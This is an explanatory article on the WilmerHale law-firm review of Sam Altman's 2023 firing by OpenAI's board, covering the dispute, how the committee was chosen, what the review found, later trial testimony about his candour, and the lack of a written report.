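# The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's firing and OpenAI's March 2024 board expansion

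## Why was Altman's firing investigated, and who was in charge?

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he had his job back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The agreement that ended the dispute included a plan to investigate it, and in December two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the American law firm WilmerHale to do so. The review ended on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI published a brief summary of the findings, returned Altman to the board and added three other directors.

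OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI as broadly capable as people) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to take large investments, especially from Microsoft, but the nonprofit kept control. When it announced the firing, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the governing body for all the company's activities, with a board whose basic responsibility was to advance the mission. The independent directors held no shares. Metz (2023) noted in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that critics faulted a structure that let such a board remove the chief executive without consulting the largest investors.

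Altman himself sat on that six-member board, as did Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who chaired it. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of Georgetown University; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. With Brockman on Altman's side, all four had to agree to form a majority. According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, three directors had left earlier in 2023 and the remaining six could not agree on replacements.

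### The firing and the return

The four directors who removed Altman (the prior board) told him at noon Pacific time on a Friday. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," and that this had hindered its work. A board depends on its chief executive for much of what it knows about the company, so this was a serious charge, but the directors gave no examples. They later said there had been no "malfeasance." Most of the evidence for their reasons came out afterwards, some of it in court.

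Microsoft had almost no warning. According to court exhibits that GeekWire examined, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Murati had known for less than a day. Brockman, who lost his board seat in the same announcement, resigned within hours, and several senior researchers followed.

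Over the weekend Altman negotiated for his return while Microsoft prepared a fallback. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the paperwork for a new subsidiary that could hire Altman and anyone who joined him. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion. On Sunday the board again decided not to reinstate Altman. It replaced Murati, who had moved to rehire him, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

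On Monday morning hundreds of employees published a letter saying they would quit unless the board resigned. By the end of the day more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed it, including Sutskever. Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) treated the letter as the turning point, which seems right, though Microsoft's offer probably did much to make the threat believable by giving the signatories somewhere else to work.

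The two sides reached an agreement in principle on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce who had also chaired Twitter's board, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. OpenAI called these three the "initial board", with Taylor as chair. SiliconANGLE's *It's over* (2023) relayed a statement by a source to The Verge that the initial board's only purpose was to find and appoint a larger board of up to nine people.

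### Who wanted an investigation

Shear was the first to publicly commit to an investigation. His post about taking the job, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) printed in full, included a plan for his first 30 days. The first item was an independent investigator who would examine "the entire process leading up to this point and generate a full report." Shear had already asked the directors for their reasons, and wrote that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. But he later threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing, according to IoT World Today's *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO*.

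The investigation then became a bargaining point. Platformer reported that Altman's team had at first called for his reinstatement and the resignation of every director. By holding out, the prior board kept D'Angelo in his seat, won a say over the new directors and got the independent investigation. A source also told Axios that the investigation was part of the agreement. These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and those close to the departing directors had an interest in making the outcome look like less of a defeat. Still, the accounts agree with each other, and in private messages that Tuesday, Altman also treated an investigation as part of the deal.

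The review began as a concession to the directors who had fired Altman and then lost the dispute over his return. By the time WilmerHale was hired, three of those four directors had left the board, and Altman, whose conduct was in question, was running the company again.

It is less clear what the two sides had agreed to investigate. Shear wanted an account of the whole process. Axios described an investigation of the events leading up to the firing, while IoT World Today, citing The Verge, described an internal investigation of Altman's conduct. An inquiry into Altman's conduct would have to cover whether he misled the directors, whereas one into the process could deal mostly with how they removed him. None of these reports quoted a precise scope, if the parties wrote one down in November.

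### How Taylor and Summers got the job

According to Platformer, the previous board had talked to Taylor about a seat before the firing, during its failed search for new members. That makes him a plausible compromise.

Much of what is public about the final choice comes from a text thread between Altman and three Microsoft executives, Nadella, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The thread became public in 2026 as an exhibit in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. On 21 November Altman told the others that Summers was confirmed and the remaining places were still open, and asked for their views on possible directors. Scott called Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, a "strong, strong no", as GeekWire reported from the unredacted version. Nadella later testified that he objected to Greene and to another candidate,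 Bing Gordon, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

Altman then proposed the board that took over, made up of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Altman would be chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into the firing. Smith disliked the idea. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, calling Summers smart "but so mercurial". Smith presumably thought that D'Angelo, who had already voted to fire Altman, would oppose him again and that Taylor would probably favour him, leaving Summers with the deciding vote. Altman replied that he would accept the board "given my conversations with him", added that "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it too.

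Altman clearly had some hand in picking the people who would review him. He presented the three names to his largest investor, had already sounded out Summers, and knew that one of the three would run the investigation. But his tone suggests he was reporting terms he could barely accept. The prior board still held the seats and had to agree to whoever filled them. The thread gives only one side of that negotiation, and the directors may equally have suggested Summers, with Altman passing the name on.

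Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the conversation and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions, according to GeekWire. The messages are a partial record because Musk's lawyers chose the exhibits to support his case. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that a jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that result does not make the messages less genuine.

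At the time, Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board", which is fair if the comparison is with the board that had just fired him. Platformer took nearly the opposite view, pointing out that Altman and Brockman had both lost their seats while a director who had voted against Altman kept his.

### The promise of an independent committee

OpenAI made the new arrangement official on 29 November by publishing messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. Taylor promised that the initial board would build a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience ranging from technology to safety to policy, and give Microsoft a non-voting observer. It would also convene "an independent committee of the Board to oversee a review of the recent events" and improve OpenAI's governance so that users, employees and others could trust the organization to last. Taylor set no deadline and did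 not mention Shear's "full report".

Altman's message, printed above Taylor's, fits a little awkwardly with the word "independent". He listed the review among the company's immediate priorities and looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps", meaning with Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He also thanked Taylor and Summers for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. None of this is improper, and much of it is what a returning chief executive would be expected to write, but it shows that Taylor and Summers had helped to settle the dispute before they took charge of investigating it.

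A special committee is a small group of directors given a single task. Boards use one to keep an inquiry out of the hands of the people it concerns. *Crisis in the C Suite* (2021), the law firm Skadden's guide for directors facing accusations against an executive, advises them to assess how serious the allegations are and to give the investigation to either the audit committee or an independent committee set up for the purpose. King & Spalding, another law firm, also prefers that independent directors "own" an investigation, meaning that they answer for both its process and its outcome.

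Whoever is in charge of an investigation picks the lawyers, agrees the questions with them, hears the findings first and decides how to respond. If the executive under investigation, or someone who owes him a position, holds those powers, outsiders have little reason to believe a finding in his favour, however careful the lawyers were.

Taylor and Summers did well on the formal test of independence. They had not been directors when Altman was fired and had not voted on it, and Altman, who was off the board, could not vote on what they did with the findings. Altman had written that D'Angelo would oversee the review with them, but when Taylor named the committee in December, he listed only himself and Summers. Taylor gave no reason, but most likely D'Angelo was left out because he had helped carry out the firing and would be a witness to it. It is harder to say whether Taylor and Summers, who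 owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, could conclude that the deal had been a mistake.

### The hiring of WilmerHale

Boards hire outside lawyers for this kind of work partly for confidentiality and partly for credibility, since lawyers on the company's payroll would be investigating their own boss. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards favour law firms because attorney-client privilege covers the problems the firms uncover. This privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers from courts and the public. He added that such inquiries can also head off later complaints that the board did nothing, and that publicizing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

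The practice was well established. In 2018 the broadcaster CBS hired two law firms less than a week after The New Yorker published sexual harassment allegations against Les Moonves, CBS's chief executive, as Bach (2018) reported for Fortune. OpenAI acted in an unusual order. Its board dismissed Altman after what it called a "deliberative review process", then agreed to take him back, and only then hired lawyers to find out what had happened.

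Taylor announced the choice of WilmerHale on 8 December, three weeks after the firing and nine days after OpenAI confirmed Altman's return. He and Summers, now the Special Committee, had interviewed "several leading law firms" and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, senior partners in WilmerHale's New York office. Sahni was a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become the firm's managing partner. His recent clients included Caroline Ellison, who had cooperated with prosecutors in their fraud case against Sam Bankman-Fried, the leader of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The firm had plenty of experience with corporate inquiries, including one into workplace culture at the video game maker Activision Blizzard, which hired it in 2021.

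OpenAI announced WilmerHale's appointment during a difficult month for the firm. Three days earlier, the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, whom its lawyers had prepared, had given narrow, legalistic answers at a congressional hearing on campus antisemitism. One of them resigned days after the hearing.

Outside lawyers disagreed about what the review was for. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought that an account of what led to the firing would help the new board make credible decisions. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor in private practice, said that the probe "feels more like a showpiece", meant to restore the confidence of investors and of employees whom the firing had upset. He was speaking from outside the inquiry, less than two weeks after the appointment, so he could judge the incentives behind the review but not how Sahni and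 Levin did the work. Smith's worry about Summers is also slight evidence against Gaugush's view, because it shows that at least one well-informed person had thought the new board might really turn on Altman.

OpenAI still had incentives to keep Altman. Nearly every employee had threatened to leave if he did not come back, and Microsoft had shown it was willing to hire them. Before OpenAI had chosen a law firm, Platformer wrote that it was unclear what an investigation would have to find to justify removing him again, especially to the staff.

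## What did the review find, and does later testimony support it?

OpenAI published a summary of about 400 words, only part of which gives WilmerHale's findings on why and how the prior board had acted. Taylor and Summers then recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board declared its "full confidence" in both men, and Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI."

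The recommendation came from the committee, and nothing in the summary shows that the lawyers recommended keeping Altman or judged whether he was a good chief executive. The committee's recommendation nearly settled the board's decision, because its members, Taylor and Summers, held two of the initial board's three seats. The third belonged to D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman in November. Taylor's word "unanimously" implies that by March D'Angelo also accepted that Altman should run the company.

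WilmerHale's own findings were that:

- a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing;
- the prior board's public statement of 17 November accurately gave its decision and its reasons;
- the directors expected to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that they would destabilize the company;
- the decision did not arise from worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast development was moving, the state of the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
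- the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns;
- the directors acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

### Permitted but not required

The finding about discretion is the closest the review came to a verdict on the firing, and it is easy to misread. Nothing OpenAI published shows WilmerHale finding that the board was wrong to fire Altman, but Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote that the review absolved the directors "while also finding that the board should not have fired Altman."

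WilmerHale placed Altman's case in the very large range of cases where directors may dismiss a chief executive or keep him, as they judge best. In other cases they don't have that choice. Law or contract can forbid a dismissal, for instance if it would punish a whistleblower. A board can also be obliged to dismiss an executive, for instance if he has been stealing and the directors would breach their own duties by keeping him.

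"Did not mandate removal" was therefore an easy standard for Altman to meet. An executive could mislead his directors several times on matters of moderate importance without obliging them to fire him. The finding is also consistent with an executive who was completely honest but lost the board's trust through carelessness or bad luck. OpenAI also did not explain what standard the lawyers used for "mandate", so readers cannot tell how bad Altman's conduct would have had to be to require his removal.

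The finding was still useful to the committee, because Taylor and Summers could hardly have endorsed the rehiring if their own lawyers had told them that Altman's conduct required his removal. The lawyers found that removal was optional, which was the minimum the two needed to hear. This doesn't mean the lawyers tailored their conclusion, but a wide range of facts about Altman would have led to it.

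### Whether Altman was candid

The prior board had accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' statement was accurate, rejecting the idea that the accusation was a cover for another reason, such as an alarming research result or a financial problem. The directors could still have been wrong about Altman's candor, because the conclusion concerns only whether they were honest about their reasons.

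The lawyers presumably formed a view on whether Altman had misled the board, since that was the charge, but OpenAI published no finding on it. The phrase "breakdown in trust" assigns no blame, and as Gerut noted at the time, the summary doesn't explain what caused the loss of trust.

Most of the public evidence on this point comes from the former directors and from Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, in which lawyers questioned the main participants under oath. Toner was the first to speak, telling the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from Twitter. She also said that Altman lied to other directors to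 try to push her off the board after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that rated the rival company Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", so the four directors took years to conclude that they could not believe him.

Toner kept to this account under oath. In video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, she said the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley described "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and grouped the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Testimony from Shivon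 Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, partly supports the point about ChatGPT. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

### Sutskever's memos

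The most detailed evidence is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote before the firing. He explained its origins when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned him for the lawsuit on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots. He sent the memo only to those three, using a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks.

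On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He told Molo that this was his view at the time and that he had thought firing Altman was appropriate. He also sent the board a similar memo criticizing Brockman.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy then showed how heavily the memo relied on Murati. Most or all of the screenshots had come from her. Sutskever had written that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, for similar behaviour. He based this on Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several other people who appeared in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had "fully believed" what Murati told him and had since learned "the critical importance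 of firsthand knowledge". Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, and he answered no.

The memo is therefore good evidence of what information the directors had, but much weaker evidence of what Altman did. The witnesses against Altman were also less independent of each other than one might assume from their number, because the outside directors relied partly on Sutskever, who relied heavily on Murati.

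Murati has since testified herself, which partly addresses that weakness. One section of the memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", referring to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, and the internal deployment safety board, which reviewed new models before release. In her recorded testimony, Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he "was telling the truth when he made that statement". Her testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman told her. Whether he lied or had misunderstood the lawyers depends on what they had told him, and Sutskever never asked Kwon.

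Murati and Sutskever both run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, so their testimony calls for some caution, but neither was clearly Altman's enemy. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive, as Khaleej Times reported. When Sutskever testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown since he left, and he thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. He had also taken Altman's side on one of Toner's examples. He considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director, and at one point he had supported removing her from the board. This shows that Altman had a respectable case for wanting her gone, though not that he was truthful with the other directors about her.

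### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he had not been trying to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", according to KTVU. Under cross-examination by Molo, he acknowledged that he and the directors had disagreed sharply, and he described "a breakdown of trust between me and the board". This is almost word for word what WilmerHale had found, and it shows that Altman could comfortably accept that finding. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that there were surely times in his life when he had not.

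A misunderstanding could reasonably explain any one of these episodes. Altman might have taken a lawyer's vague remark as clearance, or thought he didn't need to tell the board about a modest release like ChatGPT's. Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation for all of them together, which is why Toner and McCauley kept speaking of a pattern. But directors who have decided that someone is a liar will tend to read the next ambiguous remark as a lie. On the public evidence, Altman likely told colleagues and directors things that were not true. His intent is much harder to establish, and OpenAI has never published WilmerHale's view of it.

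### Were the directors worried about safety?

The finding on safety, read narrowly, fits the former directors' account. After leaving the board, Toner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2023) that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work." In 2024 she again rejected speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors. Parts of Sutskever's memo also have little to do with safety. He complained that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands from Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

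Yet several of the statements the directors came to distrust were about safety. According to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms, McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. She said he had wrongly claimed that the legal department told him the model did not need to go before the internal safety board. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described an earlier episode in a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. Farrow wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relayed that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

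Some directors apparently drew the connection themselves. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that they took the memos as proof that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted." McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the safety stakes were about to rise. According to the radio station 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

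Distrust over safety information is arguably not a safety concern. The directors' complaint was that they could not rely on Altman's word, and they would have had the same complaint if he had misled them about money. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, so he had no basis for calling the model dangerous.

The opposing argument is that a board that cannot believe what it is told about safety reviews has lost its main means of overseeing safety, even if every model so far has been harmless. OpenAI's directors did not test models themselves, so they depended on the chief executive and his staff to tell them whether the company had done its reviews. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify on nonprofit governance, took this view. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety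 review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. His answer depends on facts he did not establish, but the reasoning seems right.

WilmerHale's finding about "product safety" is probably accurate in the narrow sense that the directors did not fire Altman because they thought a particular product was dangerous. But it is misleading to take it to mean that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

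Taylor and Summers moved some way towards that broader reading in May 2024. Toner and McCauley had argued in The Economist that companies like OpenAI could not be left to regulate themselves, because self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine within days. They did not accept the pair's claims and said WilmerHale had found no AI safety concerns that warranted Altman's removal, according to Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*. If Benzinga paraphrased them faithfully, this differs from the published finding that safety concerns did not cause the decision. OpenAI published nothing on whether there were concerns that could have justified it, beyond the statement that Altman's conduct did not *mandate* removal.

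The two also defended Altman as "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They could vouch for this only from their own time on the board. A chief executive whom one board has fired for a lack of candour has a strong reason to be forthcoming with the next, so their experience is weak evidence about the years Toner was describing. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accepted some of what they wrote but doubted that they had written the essay in good faith.

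### The rushed process and its consequences

WilmerHale's criticism of the process is its best-supported finding, because the support comes from one of the people responsible. In his deposition, Sutskever agreed that the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to particular employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had done so and did not remember discussing it with the other directors. Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

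WilmerHale criticized the prior board for acting without a full inquiry, although the board's announcement of 17 November had described a "deliberative review process". WilmerHale also judged that the announcement was accurate about the board's "decision and rationales". That wording leaves out the process, which may be how the lawyers could accept the announcement and still criticize the lack of a full inquiry.

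The directors had a reason for secrecy, which OpenAI left out of the summary. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." The directors needed every vote they had, and Sutskever changed sides within three days. But if they had questioned the people mentioned in the memo, even briefly and in confidence, they would have learned how much of it was second-hand. They would also have had something to show the employees and investors who demanded an explanation.

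Sutskever's testimony also supports the finding that the directors did not foresee the upheaval. He said he had not expected the employees to cheer, but he "had not expected them to feel strongly either way."

Eddy suggested through her questions that some directors were willing to see the company fall apart. Sutskever recalled that after the firing, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. He disagreed with her. He also described brief talks that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, which he opposed but the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of. These are one man's recollections, and they concern what the directors would accept once the crisis had begun, not what they had expected on the Friday. Marcus fairly pointed out that the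 board agreed to step down and bring Altman back when nearly all the employees threatened to leave, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to destroy the company.

### The verdict of May 2026

None of this testimony led to a ruling on the firing. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late under the two- to three-year time limits for his claims. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the case, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal.

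Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment over the company's turn towards profit. At trial, the firing served mainly as evidence of Altman's honesty and of how well the nonprofit could oversee the company. The jury decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time, so it did not have to choose between Altman's account and that of the former directors. The verdict therefore does not clear Altman of the charge that he misled the board, or support WilmerHale's findings.

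## How was the review carried out, and why is there no public report?

OpenAI has disclosed little about how WilmerHale's lawyers reached their findings. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023) reported that Taylor had promised "an effective and timely review", and the lawyers finished in exactly three months. According to OpenAI, they reviewed more than 30,000 documents, "evaluated various corporate actions" and held "dozens of interviews" with members of the prior board, its advisers, executives and other witnesses. They also briefed Taylor and Summers several times on their progress and conclusions.

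Readers can learn little from these figures. Thirty thousand documents in 91 days is about 330 a day, which a team of lawyers with search software can manage easily if many of them are emails or chat messages. "Dozens" of interviews could mean 25 or 90. The Information joked that the lawyers could have saved themselves the trouble by talking to the reporters who had covered the story. That is a fair complaint about what OpenAI published, but the lawyers may have learned far more than the company made public.

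OpenAI named none of the witnesses. Taylor and Summers later confirmed two, writing in their May 2024 reply in The Economist that Toner and McCauley had both given "ample input". A law firm working for a company cannot force people to talk, and OpenAI wrote that "many" employees cooperated, which leaves open whether others declined.

The company also didn't disclose the questions or the standard of proof, meaning how sure the lawyers had to be before they treated a disputed event as fact. Civil courts usually require only that something be more likely than not, a much lower standard than criminal courts use. This matters for disputes like the one over what Altman told Murati about skipping a safety review. If he remembered the conversation differently, investigators using the civil standard might still have believed her, but if they wanted firm proof, they would probably have made no finding.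 OpenAI could have published the same phrase about a breakdown in trust in either case.

### Scope and confidentiality

Shortly before the review ended, an online commentator who had followed the affair wrote that they had heard the lawyers were looking only at the firing and were not offering witnesses confidentiality. The commentator named no source, so both claims are closer to rumour than to evidence.

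OpenAI's description of the scope is somewhat broader than the rumour. It says the committee hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman, but that the lawyers also looked at management and governance issues that had reached the previous board, and at others they found themselves. They could have gone back years, but OpenAI did not list the issues, so nobody outside can tell whether they did. For example, it is unknown whether WilmerHale examined Toner's complaint that Altman never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. OpenAI has responded that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

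If the lawyers refused to promise confidentiality, that would be normal practice. Lawyers in a corporate investigation represent the company or its committee, and they usually begin an interview by warning the employee that the client controls the attorney-client privilege and may disclose what the employee says. A refusal could still have discouraged people from speaking freely, because Altman was their boss again by then.

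### Findings without a written report

In April 2026, the New Yorker reporters Farrow and Marantz revealed that WilmerHale had never written a report. Farrow said in a Decoder podcast interview, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that he and Marantz had confirmed the lawyers gave their findings only in "oral briefings". He said many of the legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary. The newsletter Tech Brew also highlighted the lack of a written report in its account of the New Yorker article.

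On another podcast, Offline, Marantz said that the omission seemed intentional, according to the transcript in StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies* (2026). He said many sources had told him, in effect, that if the review was going to exonerate Altman anyway, there was no reason to create a "paper trail" that could cause complications.

The evidence that no report exists is stronger than the evidence about why. By Farrow's account, Altman didn't dispute that there was no report. When Farrow asked who besides Taylor and Summers had received the oral briefing, Altman answered that he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. The claim about the motive comes from unnamed people, paraphrased by a journalist. Their remark would be damning if it meant that someone had decided on exoneration in advance, but much less so if the lawyers had nearly finished and already knew where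 the evidence pointed.

Some earlier news stories seem to contradict this. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) stated that the lawyers "submitted their report today" and that OpenAI had not published it. As late as February 2026, PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), which relied on Reuters, described a report that OpenAI was keeping private. The reporters probably either assumed that a three-month investigation by a large law firm had produced a document or used "report" loosely for what the lawyers told the committee. OpenAI's March 2024 announcement mentioned "findings", a "record" and briefings, but did not claim that there was a written report.

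A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that Altman's answer about the briefings was simply a lie, though Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. If the source is right, the three outside directors who joined in March 2024 became responsible for supervising Altman without hearing the lawyers' findings about him from the lawyers themselves. Farrow also told The Verge that some directors thought the briefing should have happened. According to the host of Offline, one director told the reporters that the lack of a report could make another investigation necessary.

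Even D'Angelo, the third member of the initial board, may have heard the findings second-hand. OpenAI wrote that the Special Committee had expressed its confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings". It said the full board acted on WilmerHale's record and the committee's recommendation, which leaves unclear how much the lawyers told D'Angelo directly.

Lawyers involved in the review called it independent and careful, and one director saw no need for a written report. There is a reasonable case that a thorough review could be presented orally. The lawyers were advising two people, Taylor and Summers, who had one main decision to make and could question the lawyers at each briefing. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that they had carefully considered what Toner and McCauley told the review. OpenAI stated that the committee gave the lawyers the resources and authority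 for a comprehensive inquiry. A written report would have recorded employees' complaints about a chief executive they still worked for, and somebody might have leaked it.

Still, this defence explains why Taylor and Summers could manage without a report better than it explains why later directors should have to.

### What privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege gives lawyers a further reason to keep findings off paper. Under the US Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States*, the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. It protects those conversations but not the underlying facts, so Musk's lawyers could ask Murati under oath what Altman had told her, even if she had already told WilmerHale the same thing.

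A written report to the committee could have been just as privileged as a spoken one, but speaking limits the damage if the privilege fails. A company can lose the protection by showing the lawyers' advice to an outsider, such as an investor. A judge may decide that the lawyers were giving business advice, which the privilege does not cover. And if a company uses part of the advice to support its case, a court can make it disclose more on the same subject. An opponent who wins one of these arguments gets the full text of a written report, but only people's notes and memories of an oral briefing.

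OpenAI had good reason to expect such an opponent. Musk first sued the company on 29 February 2024, eight days before the review ended. He later dropped that case and filed the federal lawsuit that went to trial in 2026.

Because of this caution, employees, regulators and investors cannot compare the committee's published summary with anything WilmerHale wrote. The firm would presumably have objected if its client had misstated the findings, but Taylor and Summers could have left out the lawyers' view of Altman's honesty without saying anything false. Future directors will have the same problem, and it will get worse as the people involved forget details.

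Farrow said shareholders might be able to demand the underlying documents if OpenAI sells shares to the public. He was referring to section 220 of Delaware's corporate law, which lets shareholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. But shareholders can inspect only records that exist, so they might get little more than board minutes and resolutions. He also suggested stricter rules requiring companies to keep written public records of such investigations, which would address the problem more directly.

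### The Enron comparison

Farrow contrasted the OpenAI review with WilmerHale's investigations of the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, which he said ran to hundreds of published pages. He is broadly right about Enron. The firm, then called Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, was counsel to the special committee of Enron directors that issued the report. It became WilmerHale through a merger in 2004.

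The committee's chairman, William Powers, was dean of the University of Texas law school. Like Taylor and Summers, he joined the board after the events he investigated. In February 2002 his committee released a report of about 200 pages on the partnerships through which Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, had done business with his own employer. The committee examined the transactions one by one, calculated that Fastow had gained at least $30 million and criticized the board's oversight. It also disclosed that it could not compel outsiders to cooperate, and that Fastow and some other former employees had refused to answer most or all of its questions. Readers who disagreed with the conclusions could therefore see the committee's evidence and the gaps in it.

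But Enron's position was very different from that of OpenAI, a fast-growing private company. Enron had filed for bankruptcy two months earlier, and Congress and federal regulators were investigating it, so its directors had little to gain from secrecy. The comparison is good evidence that a client of this firm can have a detailed public report if it wants one, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke with normal practice, given de Bretteville's point that companies seldom gain from such publicity.

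### The review in court

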